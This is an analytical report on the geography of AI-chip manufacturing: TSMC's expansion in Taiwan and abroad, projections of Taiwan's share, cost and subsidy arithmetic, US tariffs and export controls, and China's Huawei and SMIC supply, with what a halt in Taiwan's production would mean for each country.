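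Japan has two projects that could eventually make AI chips. Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 with government backing, made its first 2-nanometre transistors at a pilot line in Hokkaido in July 2025 and aimed for mass production in 2027. TSMC planned to start 3-nanometre production at its second Kumamoto fab in 2028. TSMC's project is the safer prospect because Rapidus has never made chips in volume, but TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that the Kumamoto schedule depended on customers and the market.

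The first Kumamoto fab has been mass-producing older kinds of chips for cameras, cars and industry since the end of 2024. TSMC's fab in Dresden, Germany, is still under construction and will make similar ones. These two plants increase the number of TSMC fabs outside Taiwan and would help carmakers in a war, but they cannot make the processors for modern AI chips.

Two large projects in neighbouring Texas counties might add to the American total in the 2030s. For one of them, TSMC applied on 23 November 2026 for tax breaks on a $22.6 billion fab in Brazos County that would make chips at 2 nanometres or below. Most of the tool spending would come in 2030, and production would start in 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC's $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn't make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). The state comptroller has recommended the application, and the local school district will hold a hearing on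 10 December (KXXV, 2026, *Texas comptroller backs TSMC bid for state incentive*).

TSMC has not made a final decision on building a fab in Texas, and its application lists more land in Arizona as an alternative, according to *台積電德州設廠細節曝* (黃, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The decision may therefore affect which state gets a fab more than how many the US gets.

The other project is Terafab, which Musk's rocket company SpaceX wants to build in Grimes County. The first phase could cost $55 billion and all four phases $119 billion, according to *School districts approve $1.66 billion in tax breaks for SpaceX chipmaking plant* (Leinfelder, 2026). The chips would go into internet satellites and the data centres that Musk hopes to launch into space, so at least some would probably be AI chips. If construction began in 2027, Wei's figure of three to five years would put full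 production between 2030 and 2032, or later if SpaceX had to develop its own process. A company new to chipmaking is unlikely to build a leading-edge fab faster than TSMC has in Arizona.

### Taiwan is building too

These projects would quickly lower Taiwan's share if TSMC stopped expanding at home, but it does not plan to. Kung Ming-hsin, Taiwan's economy minister, said in July 2026 that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and CoWoS plants on the island, and he did not expect the United States ever to match that number, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026). The 12 facilities announced for Arizona are not so far behind, but counting plants is a crude comparison because they differ in size. The plants in Taiwan also mostly add to a large existing base, whereas Arizona started from nothing.

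Packaging capacity in Taiwan is growing especially fast. TrendForce expects TSMC to expand its CoWoS capacity by more than 60% by 2027, before its Arizona packaging plant is due to open. Much of the new capacity is in Taibao, in southern Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes the city as becoming one of the world's largest packaging bases. Each new plant there eases the shortage of AI chips but also increases the packaging capacity that a blockade could cut off.

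If Taiwan keeps expanding too, new fabs abroad will raise the share of chips made outside Taiwan by less than their own growth suggests. Suppose Taiwan makes 90 of every 100 leading-edge wafers. If capacity abroad then grows tenfold, from 10 to 100, while Taiwan's grows fivefold, from 90 to 450, the outside share rises from 10% to only 18% (100 of 550 wafers). Over ten years, this would mean growth of 26% a year abroad and 17% a year in Taiwan.

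The share of wafers made outside Taiwan depends on how much faster capacity grows abroad than in Taiwan. At the start, fabs abroad make one wafer for every nine made in Taiwan, and at the end they make two. To reach a 40% share, they would have to make six for every nine, which would require capacity abroad to grow thirtyfold while Taiwan's grew fivefold.

### The projections and why they differ

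The most pessimistic projections about dispersal come from Taiwan. In January 2026, Kung expected capacity at 5 nanometres and below to be split 85% to Taiwan and 15% to the United States in 2030, and 80% to 20% in 2036. In the same month, Lien Hsien-ming, president of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research in Taipei, estimated that less than 15% of TSMC's advanced production would be in the United States by 2029. According to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026), he based this on the construction schedule, because the third Arizona fab will struggle to reach mass production by then, leaving only two.

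TrendForce expects a larger shift. In 2025 it projected that Taiwan would have 58% of the world's advanced foundry capacity in 2030 and the United States 22%. It later put the US share at 28%.

American officials have spoken of much larger shares. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called for a 50–50 split in September 2025. In January 2026 he said he wanted 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain and production in the United States, and threatened 100% tariffs otherwise. Taiwan's government called moving 40% "impossible", according to Cyprus Mail's *Taiwan tells US it is 'impossible' to move 40 per cent* (2026). Lutnick still said in September 2026 that Taiwan "will bring 40% of their chip production to America", as TaiwanPlus' *Lutnick* reported. Trump went further in July 2026, predicting that the United States would make 40 to 60% of the world's chips by the end of his term, according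 to Chen, Lien and colleagues in *Trump Predicts US Will Return to Dominate Global Chip Production*.

| Who and when | What the share measures | Year | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kung, January 2026 | Capacity at 5 nm and below, split between the two | 2030 | 85% | 15% |
| Kung, January 2026 | The same | 2036 | 80% | 20% |
| Lien, January 2026 | TSMC's advanced chips only | 2029 | Not given | Under 15% |
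| TrendForce, 2025 | World advanced foundry capacity, usually 16 nm and below | 2030 | 58% | 22% |
| TrendForce, later estimate | The same | 2030 | Not given | 28% |
| Lutnick, September 2025 | American demand for chips (target) | None | Not given | 50% |
| Lutnick, 2026 | Taiwan's chip production, no node given (target) | Early 2029 | Not given | 40% |
| Trump, July 2026 | All the world's chips | Early 2029 | Not given | 40–60% |

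Kung's shares for Taiwan and the United States add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for South Korea or Japan, while TrendForce's leave 20% for other countries. This difference doesn't explain the gap between their figures for the American share, because correcting for it widens the gap. If TrendForce's figures covered only Taiwan and the United States, the American share would be 27.5%, nearly twice Kung's 15%.

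Most of the difference probably comes from the cut-off for advanced chips. TrendForce usually counts everything from 16 nanometres down, which includes older American plants, such as GlobalFoundries' fab in New York, that cannot make modern AI processors. Kung's cut-off of 5 nanometres is much closer to what AI chips need, so his figures are the better guide, even though his government has an interest in assuring voters that the industry is not leaving.

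Lien's estimate supports Kung's, but it is not quite independent evidence because both depend on the same few Arizona fabs opening on schedule. Lien's estimate also leaves out Samsung and Intel, whose American fabs could raise the US share if they won AI customers. Lien made his estimate before TSMC added the $100 billion in July, but this hardly matters for 2029 because the new fabs could not be running by then.

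Lutnick's 50% is closer to these projections than it looks. He meant that American fabs should supply half of American demand, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Must Help US to Make Half Its Chips, Commerce Chief Says* (2025). If American buyers wanted 30% of the world's chips, half of their demand would be 15% of the world total. The same target would be far more ambitious for AI chips. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so half of American demand would be about 36% of the world total.

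The 40% target is hard to reconcile with the construction schedule. Trump's term ends in January 2029, when TSMC will probably have two Arizona fabs in volume production. Those two would hold 40% of its advanced capacity only if TSMC had just three fabs of the same size in Taiwan, but it is building several there for the 2-nanometre process alone.

The projections also imply that production will disperse slowly after 2030. For the American share to rise from 15% to 20% between 2030 and 2036, American capacity would need to grow only about 6% a year faster than Taiwan's. If Taiwan's capacity doubled in those six years, America's would grow to 2.8 times its starting size, and Taiwan would still have four-fifths of the total.

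### How an earlier projection turned out

In 2023, TrendForce projected that Taiwan's share of advanced foundry capacity would fall to 66% by 2026. This may have come true under TrendForce's definition of "advanced", which includes many older fabs. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the global foundry market in 2026 at more than 78%. Both figures can be right, because market share normally measures sales, and expensive AI chips raise Taiwan's share of sales without changing its share of capacity.

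In late 2025, most capacity at 3 to 5 nanometres and every CoWoS plant were still in Taiwan. The one running fab in Arizona, which also supplies Apple and AMD, cannot have changed this situation much in a year. The 66% figure therefore did not mean that a third of AI chip production would be safe by 2026.

The construction plans of the time were also too optimistic. In December 2022, TSMC said its second Arizona fab would begin production in 2026. It later moved the date to 2028, then brought it forward to the second half of 2027 after American customers pressed it to hurry. TSMC's first Arizona fab recovered from its delay and narrowly met its original target of 2024. Samsung's fab in Taylor missed its date by at least a year and a half, and Intel's in Ohio by at least five years.

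Schedules seem to depend heavily on customer orders. TSMC has more orders than it can fill and has sped up its second Arizona fab, whereas Samsung and Intel slowed down when they had too few. Strong demand for AI chips is therefore a reason to expect current plans to slip less than those of 2022. But the shortage of skilled workers that delayed TSMC's first Arizona fab could return, because the company is now working on several sites there at once.

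### What announcements can prove

Announcements are most useful for showing which fabs will not be ready by a given date. If the fifth Arizona fab takes the usual 38 months to build and one to two years to ramp up, it will finish construction in early 2030 and reach full output in 2031 or 2032. TSMC's schedule for Texas is similar, with construction starting in 2027 and production in 2031. Fabs announced in 2026 would therefore be of almost no use in a war that started in 2028, whatever their eventual size.

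They are much weaker evidence that a fab will open. A company can postpone a building, as Intel did, or keep a finished shell empty until customers appear. The sums of money are even weaker evidence, because TSMC has set no end date for spending the $265 billion. Some official totals also combine different kinds of commitment. The January 2026 trade deal between the United States and Taiwan refers to two separate sums of $250 billion, and Lien has warned that American officials add credit guarantees to direct investment.

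An operating fab will not necessarily make AI chips. AI companies still have to choose it and qualify their designs there, and its effect on the share of production that would survive a conflict depends on packaging. Amkor's and TSMC's plans suggest that the United States could begin both making and packaging leading AI chips domestically in 2027 or 2028, but the number of chips is not clear from those plans.

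## What decides where the next fab is built

In October 2026, TSMC was planning 13 new leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's report on the company's quarterly earnings call. If all the plants were the same size, about 30% of the new capacity would be outside Taiwan. That is well above the present share, so growth at this split would gradually raise the share abroad toward 30%, but never past it. For example, if fabs abroad started with 10% of capacity and got 30% of everything added, they would have 20% once total capacity had doubled and 26% once it had grown fivefold.

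Very large growth would therefore move most production out of Taiwan only if it changed where companies put the next fab. Shortages of electricity and engineers could do that in the 2030s. So far, most of the pressure to build abroad seems to have come from American customers and the American government.

### Why a new fab usually goes near the old ones

Each new fab in Taiwan makes the island a slightly better place to build the next one. Fabs depend on outside firms for chemicals, spare parts and tool repairs, and those firms set up where they can serve many fabs. TSMC can staff a new fab in Tainan with engineers from elsewhere in Taiwan, whereas it had to send hundreds of people across the Pacific to equip its first one in Arizona. Its researchers are also in Taiwan, so new processes start there.

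The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, thinks the United States could build up similar advantages but would probably need decades. It gives no calculation to support this. TSMC's good early yields in Arizona show that a single fab can catch up much sooner, though the hundreds of firms around a fab are harder to copy than the fab itself.

While AI chips are scarce, speed may matter more than anything else in deciding where to build a fab. In October 2026, TSMC responded to strong demand for 3-nanometre chips by adding another fab in Tainan, which it expects to reach volume production in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months after the announcement. A typical fab in Taiwan takes 19 months just to build, so TSMC had probably done some of the work already.

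No new American site could have matched that date. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC broke ground on its third Arizona fab in spring 2025 and will start moving in tools in September 2027. That is about 29 months from groundbreaking to the first tools, compared with 20 for the first Arizona fab. Experience has not obviously made TSMC faster there, although a company may leave a building empty until it needs the capacity.

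### How much more Arizona costs

Building a fab costs about twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. But construction is only part of the cost of a chip, and estimates of the gap in total cost vary widely. TechInsights, a chip research firm, gave the lowest estimate, because tools account for most of the cost of a wafer and sell for the same price everywhere. Lisa Su, who runs AMD, and Morris Chang, who founded TSMC, gave higher estimates.

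| Who and when | What the estimate covers | Extra cost in the US |
|---|---|---|
| TechInsights, 2025 | Processing a wafer in Arizona | Under 10% |
| Su, 2025 | Chips AMD buys from TSMC's Arizona fab | 5–20% |
| Chang, 2022 | Making chips in the US | About 50% |

TSMC's forecasts fit Chang's figure best. In July 2026 TSMC said its overseas fabs would lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by 2 to 3 percentage points over the next several years and later by 3 to 4. Its margin at the time was 67.7%, so it spent about 32 cents of each dollar of revenue on production.

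If overseas fabs eventually bring in 20% of TSMC's revenue, their margin would have to be 15 to 20 points below that of its Taiwan fabs to lower the company's margin by 3 to 4 points. They would then spend 47 to 52 cents of each dollar of revenue on production, roughly 50–60% more than the Taiwan fabs. This estimate is rough because the 20% is a guess and the overseas fabs include plants in Japan and Germany that make older, less profitable chips. The true cost gap could also be larger if TSMC charges more for chips made in Arizona, because customers would already be paying part of the difference. Its prices do vary with where it makes a chip, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*.

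TSMC can easily afford this. Its margin was 59.5% in the third quarter of 2025 (*Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2025) and rose by 8 points over the next three quarters, even as the company expanded abroad. On the same call, TSMC cut its estimate of how much the overseas fabs would reduce that year's margin from 2–3 points to 1–2, according to the market-data service Stock Alarm. Starting up the 2-nanometre process, mostly in Taiwan, was expected to reduce the margin by 3 to 4 points in late 2026, as much as the overseas fabs at their most expensive.

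The cost gap matters even less to someone buying AI chips. Suppose a $30,000 AI chip contains processor dies that cost $1,000 to make in Taiwan. Making them in Arizona for 50% more would add $500, less than 2% of the chip's price. Cost is a good reason to keep making cheap chips in Taiwan, but for AI chips the delay is a much bigger obstacle than cost.

### How many more fabs Taiwan has room for

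Electricity is probably the tightest limit. TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2024, and S&P Global Ratings projected that year that the share would reach about 24% by 2030. If TSMC's capacity in Taiwan grew fivefold with the same energy use per wafer, the company would need about 40% as much electricity as all of Taiwan used in 2024.

How much expansion is possible depends on how fast Taiwan adds power and who gets it. Suppose supply grows by 2% a year for ten years:

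- If TSMC gets half of the increase, it can expand about 2.4 times.
- If it gets all of the increase, it can expand about 3.7 times.
- For a fivefold expansion, supply would have to grow by 2.8% a year, with all of the increase going to TSMC.

These figures may be generous because newer processes tend to use more energy per wafer, but Taiwan could also add power faster. It closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025 and is relying more on imported gas. In a February 2026 trade agreement with the United States, it planned to buy $44.4 billion of liquefied natural gas and crude oil between 2025 and 2029, along with $25.2 billion of power equipment and other machinery, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. More gas would let Taiwan run more fabs in peacetime, but a blockade could stop all of them.

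Skilled staff will also become harder to find in Taiwan. Births there fell from about 305,000 in 2000 to 167,000 in 2010, so the number of people turning 22 will fall by about 45% between 2022 and 2032. TSMC can avoid losing staff overall by outbidding other Taiwanese employers for engineers and recruiting abroad. But if it wants to grow several times over, it cannot count on a shrinking pool of graduates.

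Land and water seem to be weaker constraints. In 2023, TSMC gave up a site at Longtan, in northern Taiwan, after residents protested, and found room elsewhere on the island. During the 2021 drought, the government cut off irrigation to large areas of farmland while TSMC trucked in water for its fabs. Both episodes suggest that when the chip industry runs short of land or water in one place, Taiwan first looks for more elsewhere on the island.

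Under these limits, TSMC could probably expand two- to fourfold at home over a decade. That is enough for its current plans, but would not be if AI companies needed ten times as many wafers. In July 2026, TSMC said it foresaw no bottlenecks to its current plans, though it was talking mainly about the supply of tools.

### Customers and subsidies

A customer worried about Taiwan can ask for a second supplier, such as Samsung or Intel, or a second location run by the same supplier. TSMC would much rather offer the second location. TSMC's C.C. Wei said in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others. It was also discussing Terafab, Musk's planned chip project in Texas, on condition that TSMC would run the plant, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*.

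TSMC's plans for America have grown quickly. In June 2026, Wei told shareholders that the company's two plots in Arizona would be enough for the next ten years, according to Washinmura's *TSMC Chairman Wei Zhejia Addresses US Fab Progress, Competition, and More* (2026). In July he announced another $100 billion for Arizona, and by October he had sent a team to look at sites in Texas. But in both July and October, TSMC was planning 13 plants in Taiwan, so the new American projects do not seem to have replaced Taiwanese ones.

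The US Department of Commerce presented the July investment as a result of the January trade deal between the United States and Taiwan. Wei thanked the administration but said the purpose was to meet demand from American customers. Both had reasons to favor their own explanations. Wei also told analysts that the construction schedule would depend on the market, which suggests that politics has more influence than customers over the announcements but less over the pace of construction.

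Subsidies have removed much of the extra cost of building fabs in the United States. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for domestic chip manufacturing and created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in a fab. Congress raised the credit to 35% in July 2025. TSMC won $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona fabs.

Suppose an American fab costs $20 billion, with $14 billion for tools and $6 billion for a building that would cost $3 billion in Taiwan. The credit returns $7 billion, more than twice the extra cost of the building. Construction cost is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid Arizona, although the American fab still costs more to run and Taiwan has its own tax breaks.

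The 2022 act limits the credit to projects that begin construction by the end of 2026, and Congress kept that deadline when it raised the rate. The deadline may partly explain why TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab four weeks before it. A Texas fab started in 2027 would not qualify unless Congress extends the credit or early work on the site counts as the start of construction.

### A chip tariff that spares data centres

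On 14 January 2026, Trump announced a 25% tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, including AI chips such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X (Digital Policy Alert, *President signed Proclamation invoking Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act*). Section 232 allows tariffs on national security grounds. Trump's proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), cites the fact that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs.

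But the tariff exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, repairs, the public sector, and most consumer and industrial uses in the United States. It applies mainly to chips that are imported and then re-exported. In the first half of 2026, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed (Hsiao 2026, *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*). A 25% tariff on all of them would have cost about $36 billion.

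The proclamation also describes a second phase, with a broader tariff at a "significant" rate and discounts for companies that invest in American production. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had to report to Trump on data-centre chips by 1 July to help him decide whether to keep exempting them. The government had not published that report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). On 2 September, Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would pay no tariffs and that others should expect them, The Korea Times reported. No broader tariff seems to have followed by early December.

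The tariff is therefore still only a threat for AI chips, but companies plan fabs years ahead and have to take it seriously. If the exemption ended, a 25% tariff on the $30,000 chip in the earlier example would be $7,500, fifteen times the extra cost of making its dies in Arizona. Every buyer would want American-made chips, but there would be far too few for several years.

In the meantime, a tariff meant to attract fabs might lead some of their customers to build data centres in other countries. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a technology lobby group, estimated that ending the exemption would cost the American economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. About $450 billion of planned capacity would be cancelled, delayed or built elsewhere, Stan reports. The group's members include companies that would pay the tariff, so its numbers are probably high.

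### What the January deal rewards

The day after the proclamation, the United States and Taiwan signed their trade deal. Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion directly in American chip, energy and AI production, according to the Commerce Department's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. Taiwan will also provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, promising to repay lenders if a company cannot. The guarantees are meant to help the rest of the supply chain follow TSMC to the United States. In the long run they may matter more than the direct investment, because Taiwan's suppliers are the hardest part of its advantage to copy.

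The commitment to direct investment is looser than it sounds. The deal sets no deadline, and at the time it was unclear whether the $165 billion that TSMC had already promised would count, according to Focus Taiwan. If all of TSMC's $265 billion for Arizona counts, it meets the target by itself.

The deal also sets how much a Taiwanese company could import without paying Section 232 tariffs. For example, a company building American fabs for 100,000 wafers a year could import 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year tariff-free during construction, and 150,000 once the fabs are finished. It could then sell 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a year in the United States without paying the tariff, with 40% of them made there, which matches Lutnick's target, perhaps by coincidence.

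This gives companies a reason to keep building in America, since their allowance shrinks when they stop. But it also rewards production in Taiwan, because each wafer made in America lets a company import at least one and a half more. The deal therefore favours expanding production in both places over moving it from one to the other. The allowance makes no difference to most AI chips as long as data centres remain exempt.

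### Taiwan keeps the newest nodes

Taiwan's government wants chipmakers to expand at home as they expand abroad. Its vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that companies would invest abroad only while they kept growing at home, and that Taiwan would keep more capacity than the United States or any other country, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity*. The government accepts TSMC's overseas fabs as long as the most advanced technology stays in Taiwan.

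Officials have described this rule in two ways. The older version, "N minus one", requires fabs abroad to be at least one generation behind Taiwan. In late 2025, officials spoke of a stricter "N minus two". For AI chips, the difference is large:

| Newest node in Taiwan | Allowed abroad under N minus one | Allowed abroad under N minus two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 nm, since late 2025 | 3 nm | 5 nm, including 4 nm |
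| A14, planned for 2028 | 2 nm | 3 nm |

The leading AI chips of 2026 are made on a 3-nanometre process, one generation behind the newest. The older version of the rule allows fabs abroad to make these chips, but the stricter version allows only their predecessors, which the first Arizona fab makes now. The second Arizona fab is due to start 3-nanometre production in late 2027, before the A14 process is ready. The stricter version would therefore delay that production unless officials made an exception or counted A16, the successor to 2 nanometres, as a separate generation.

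AI companies have lost little so far by staying behind the newest node. In the second quarter of 2026, the 2-nanometre process brought in only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for 3 nanometres and 33% for 5. But phone makers, once the main buyers of each new node, accounted for only 22% of revenue that quarter, while high-performance computing, which includes AI, accounted for 66%. Wei said customers in both groups were showing strong interest in A14. If AI companies adopt it as soon as it is available, the best AI chips will come only from Taiwan under either version of the rule.

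TSMC expects A14 chips to use 25–30% less power than 2-nanometre ones at the same speed. Being limited to the older node during a war would hurt data centres that are short of electricity, but far less than getting no new chips at all. The rule does more harm indirectly, by keeping the people who develop new processes in Taiwan.

### Would faster growth spread production out?

The evidence so far suggests that TSMC still prefers to build within its existing cluster in Taiwan. When it needed more 3-nanometre capacity quickly, it added a fab in Tainan. Subsidies, tariff threats and pressure from customers have helped expand its American plans enormously, but its plans for Taiwan have not shrunk. The Stimson Center doubts that American production will keep up with demand. If it doesn't, the United States could build many fabs and still import more chips every year.

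The argument that expansion will push new fabs outside Taiwan applies mostly to the longer term. Taiwan probably cannot supply the electricity and engineers for a tenfold expansion within a decade, so much of that growth would have to happen elsewhere. A twofold or threefold expansion could stay mostly in Taiwan. Companies cannot build much more than that in the next several years, so the smaller expansion is the relevant case for a war in that period.

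The best way to tell whether growth is spilling over from Taiwan to other countries is to track the share of each year's new leading-edge capacity, measured in wafers, not dollars, that companies start building outside Taiwan. American policy makes that share hard to interpret now, but the tax credit's deadline offers a test. If companies start more fabs abroad in 2027 and 2028 without new subsidies or tariffs, while projects in Taiwan wait for power, growth is spilling over. If they start fewer, and urgent orders keep going to places like Tainan, even a much larger chip industry will probably remain centred on Taiwan.

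## Export controls and China's separate chip supply

China is the one large market for AI chips that cannot freely buy from Taiwan. The United States limits which chips Nvidia can sell there and what TSMC can make for Chinese customers, so Chinese companies are building their own supply. That supply would probably continue if Taiwan's fabs stopped, but it is small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

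### The controls in late 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the controls. It has expanded them since October 2022, though not steadily. In December 2024 it tightened the limits on chips and chipmaking tools and began to control high-bandwidth memory (HBM) (Cleary Trade Watch, 2025). In January 2025 it added checks on foundries' customers and a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the licensing system. In January 2026 BIS loosened its policy and began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

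The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and mostly tightens the controls. Chinese companies had been renting advanced chips in other countries' data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion to China. It exempts systems that online retailers and social media companies use, according to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

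The rule change for foundries matters more here. Since 2025, BIS has presumed that an advanced chip is meant for AI data centres unless the foundry can show otherwise. TSMC could show this for some Chinese designs by checking their technical characteristics, and some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to its 7-nanometre process until November. The new rule no longer lets TSMC rely on those checks. TSMC has halted the affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It generally limits these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging.

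Samsung has also paused some shipments, though nobody has confirmed the volume. Its Chinese customers include ByteDance and Baidu's chip business, Kunlun (박 (2026), in *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단*).

The most important export control on chipmaking tools covers advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto wafers. Epoch AI doubts that China will have its own versions before 2030. But China can still import most of the equipment for bonding one chip on top of another. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of that year.

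### From TSMC's wafers to SMIC's

Huawei's last two generations of AI chips show how the controls push production out of Taiwan. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea. In 2024, Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Chinese firms also stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the controls on memory took effect. For its next chip, the Ascend 950, Huawei depends much more on SMIC, China's leading foundry.

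Chinese regulators are considering a ban on local companies using overseas foundries for advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. If the U.S. and Chinese governments both keep Chinese designers away from TSMC, SMIC will have customers for as many advanced wafers as it can make, even though its process is worse than TSMC's.

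The best mass-production process at the Chinese chipmaker SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects the gap to stay at about a factor of two through 2030.

SMIC's yields are probably low too, though it does not publish them. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of Huawei's small, 137-square-millimetre phone dies work. If defects were equally common on larger dies, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. By the same arithmetic, about 18% would work at 665 square millimetres, the size of each die in the 910C, and about 35% at 400, the size in the 950. This is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller when it moved to SMIC. Smaller dies give it more working chips but leave less silicon in each for computing.

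### How much China can make

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. To compare different chips, Epoch AI counts "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. By this measure, Huawei will produce 880,000 and Nvidia 23 million. The true gap is probably wider, because the measure doesn't account for Huawei's weaker software.

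Memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory than HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of these chips use foreign memory from a stockpile that will probably run out this year. The chips with Chinese memory are a better measure of what China can sustain alone, and they add up to roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2% of Nvidia's output.

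China's own supply of AI chips over the next few years depends mainly on CXMT, its largest memory maker. CXMT may raise the capacity it devotes to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from 30,000 wafers a month in 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, would produce only about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The estimate excludes chips with slower memory, which could add to the total. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could reach 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

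Huawei's data centres are also small by American standards. Its site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI calculated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) that this is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than Huawei will produce in all of 2026. Horinger isn't fully independent of Taiwan either, because it uses 910C chips, many of which reportedly contain TSMC dies.

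But Chinese chips are now doing useful work. In December 2026 the AI company DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. "Substantial" is vague, but DeepSeek's plans suggest more than a trial. TechNode (2026) reported in September that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of the 950DT version in Inner Mongolia, as fast as Huawei can make them. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate of 950DT production for the whole year.

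DeepSeek plans to use those chips to run models, not to train them. Training is harder to move to Huawei's chips, partly because thousands of them have to work together reliably for weeks. When DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not finish a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware reports that a team led by Huawei has since used at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips to give DeepSeek models further training after their main run. The South China Morning Post reported that the leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training when DeepSeek released V4.

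### Who would lose what

China would also lose a source of computing power if Taiwan stopped making chips, because TSMC makes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. Legal sales alone could be large. Three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In a war, the United States would almost certainly stop those sales and crack down on smuggling.

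| | If Taiwan stops in 2027 | If Taiwan stops in 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Loses nearly all new AI chips, because little packaging exists elsewhere | Keeps Arizona's output if the packaging plants there are running |
| South Korea | Keeps its memory fabs but loses most of its HBM customers | Can still sell HBM to chipmakers in the US and perhaps Japan |
| Japan and Europe | Lose imported AI chips and make almost none | Japan may have 3-nanometre fabs, while Europe still imports |
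| China | Loses Nvidia's chips but keeps Huawei's small output | Loses Nvidia's chips but may have a much larger supply of its own |

The November rule reduces what China would lose in a blockade of Taiwan, because China would no longer depend on TSMC for designs that had moved to SMIC, or on rented data centres that had already closed to Chinese customers. The controls therefore hurt China now but leave it less exposed to a later halt in Taiwan's chip production. This does not settle whether they make an attack more likely.

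In a conflict, China could easily gain ground in new chip production. If Nvidia lost more than about 96% of its output in 2026, it would fall behind Huawei. A loss that large could happen in 2027 if no plant outside Taiwan was ready to package the wafers made in Arizona.

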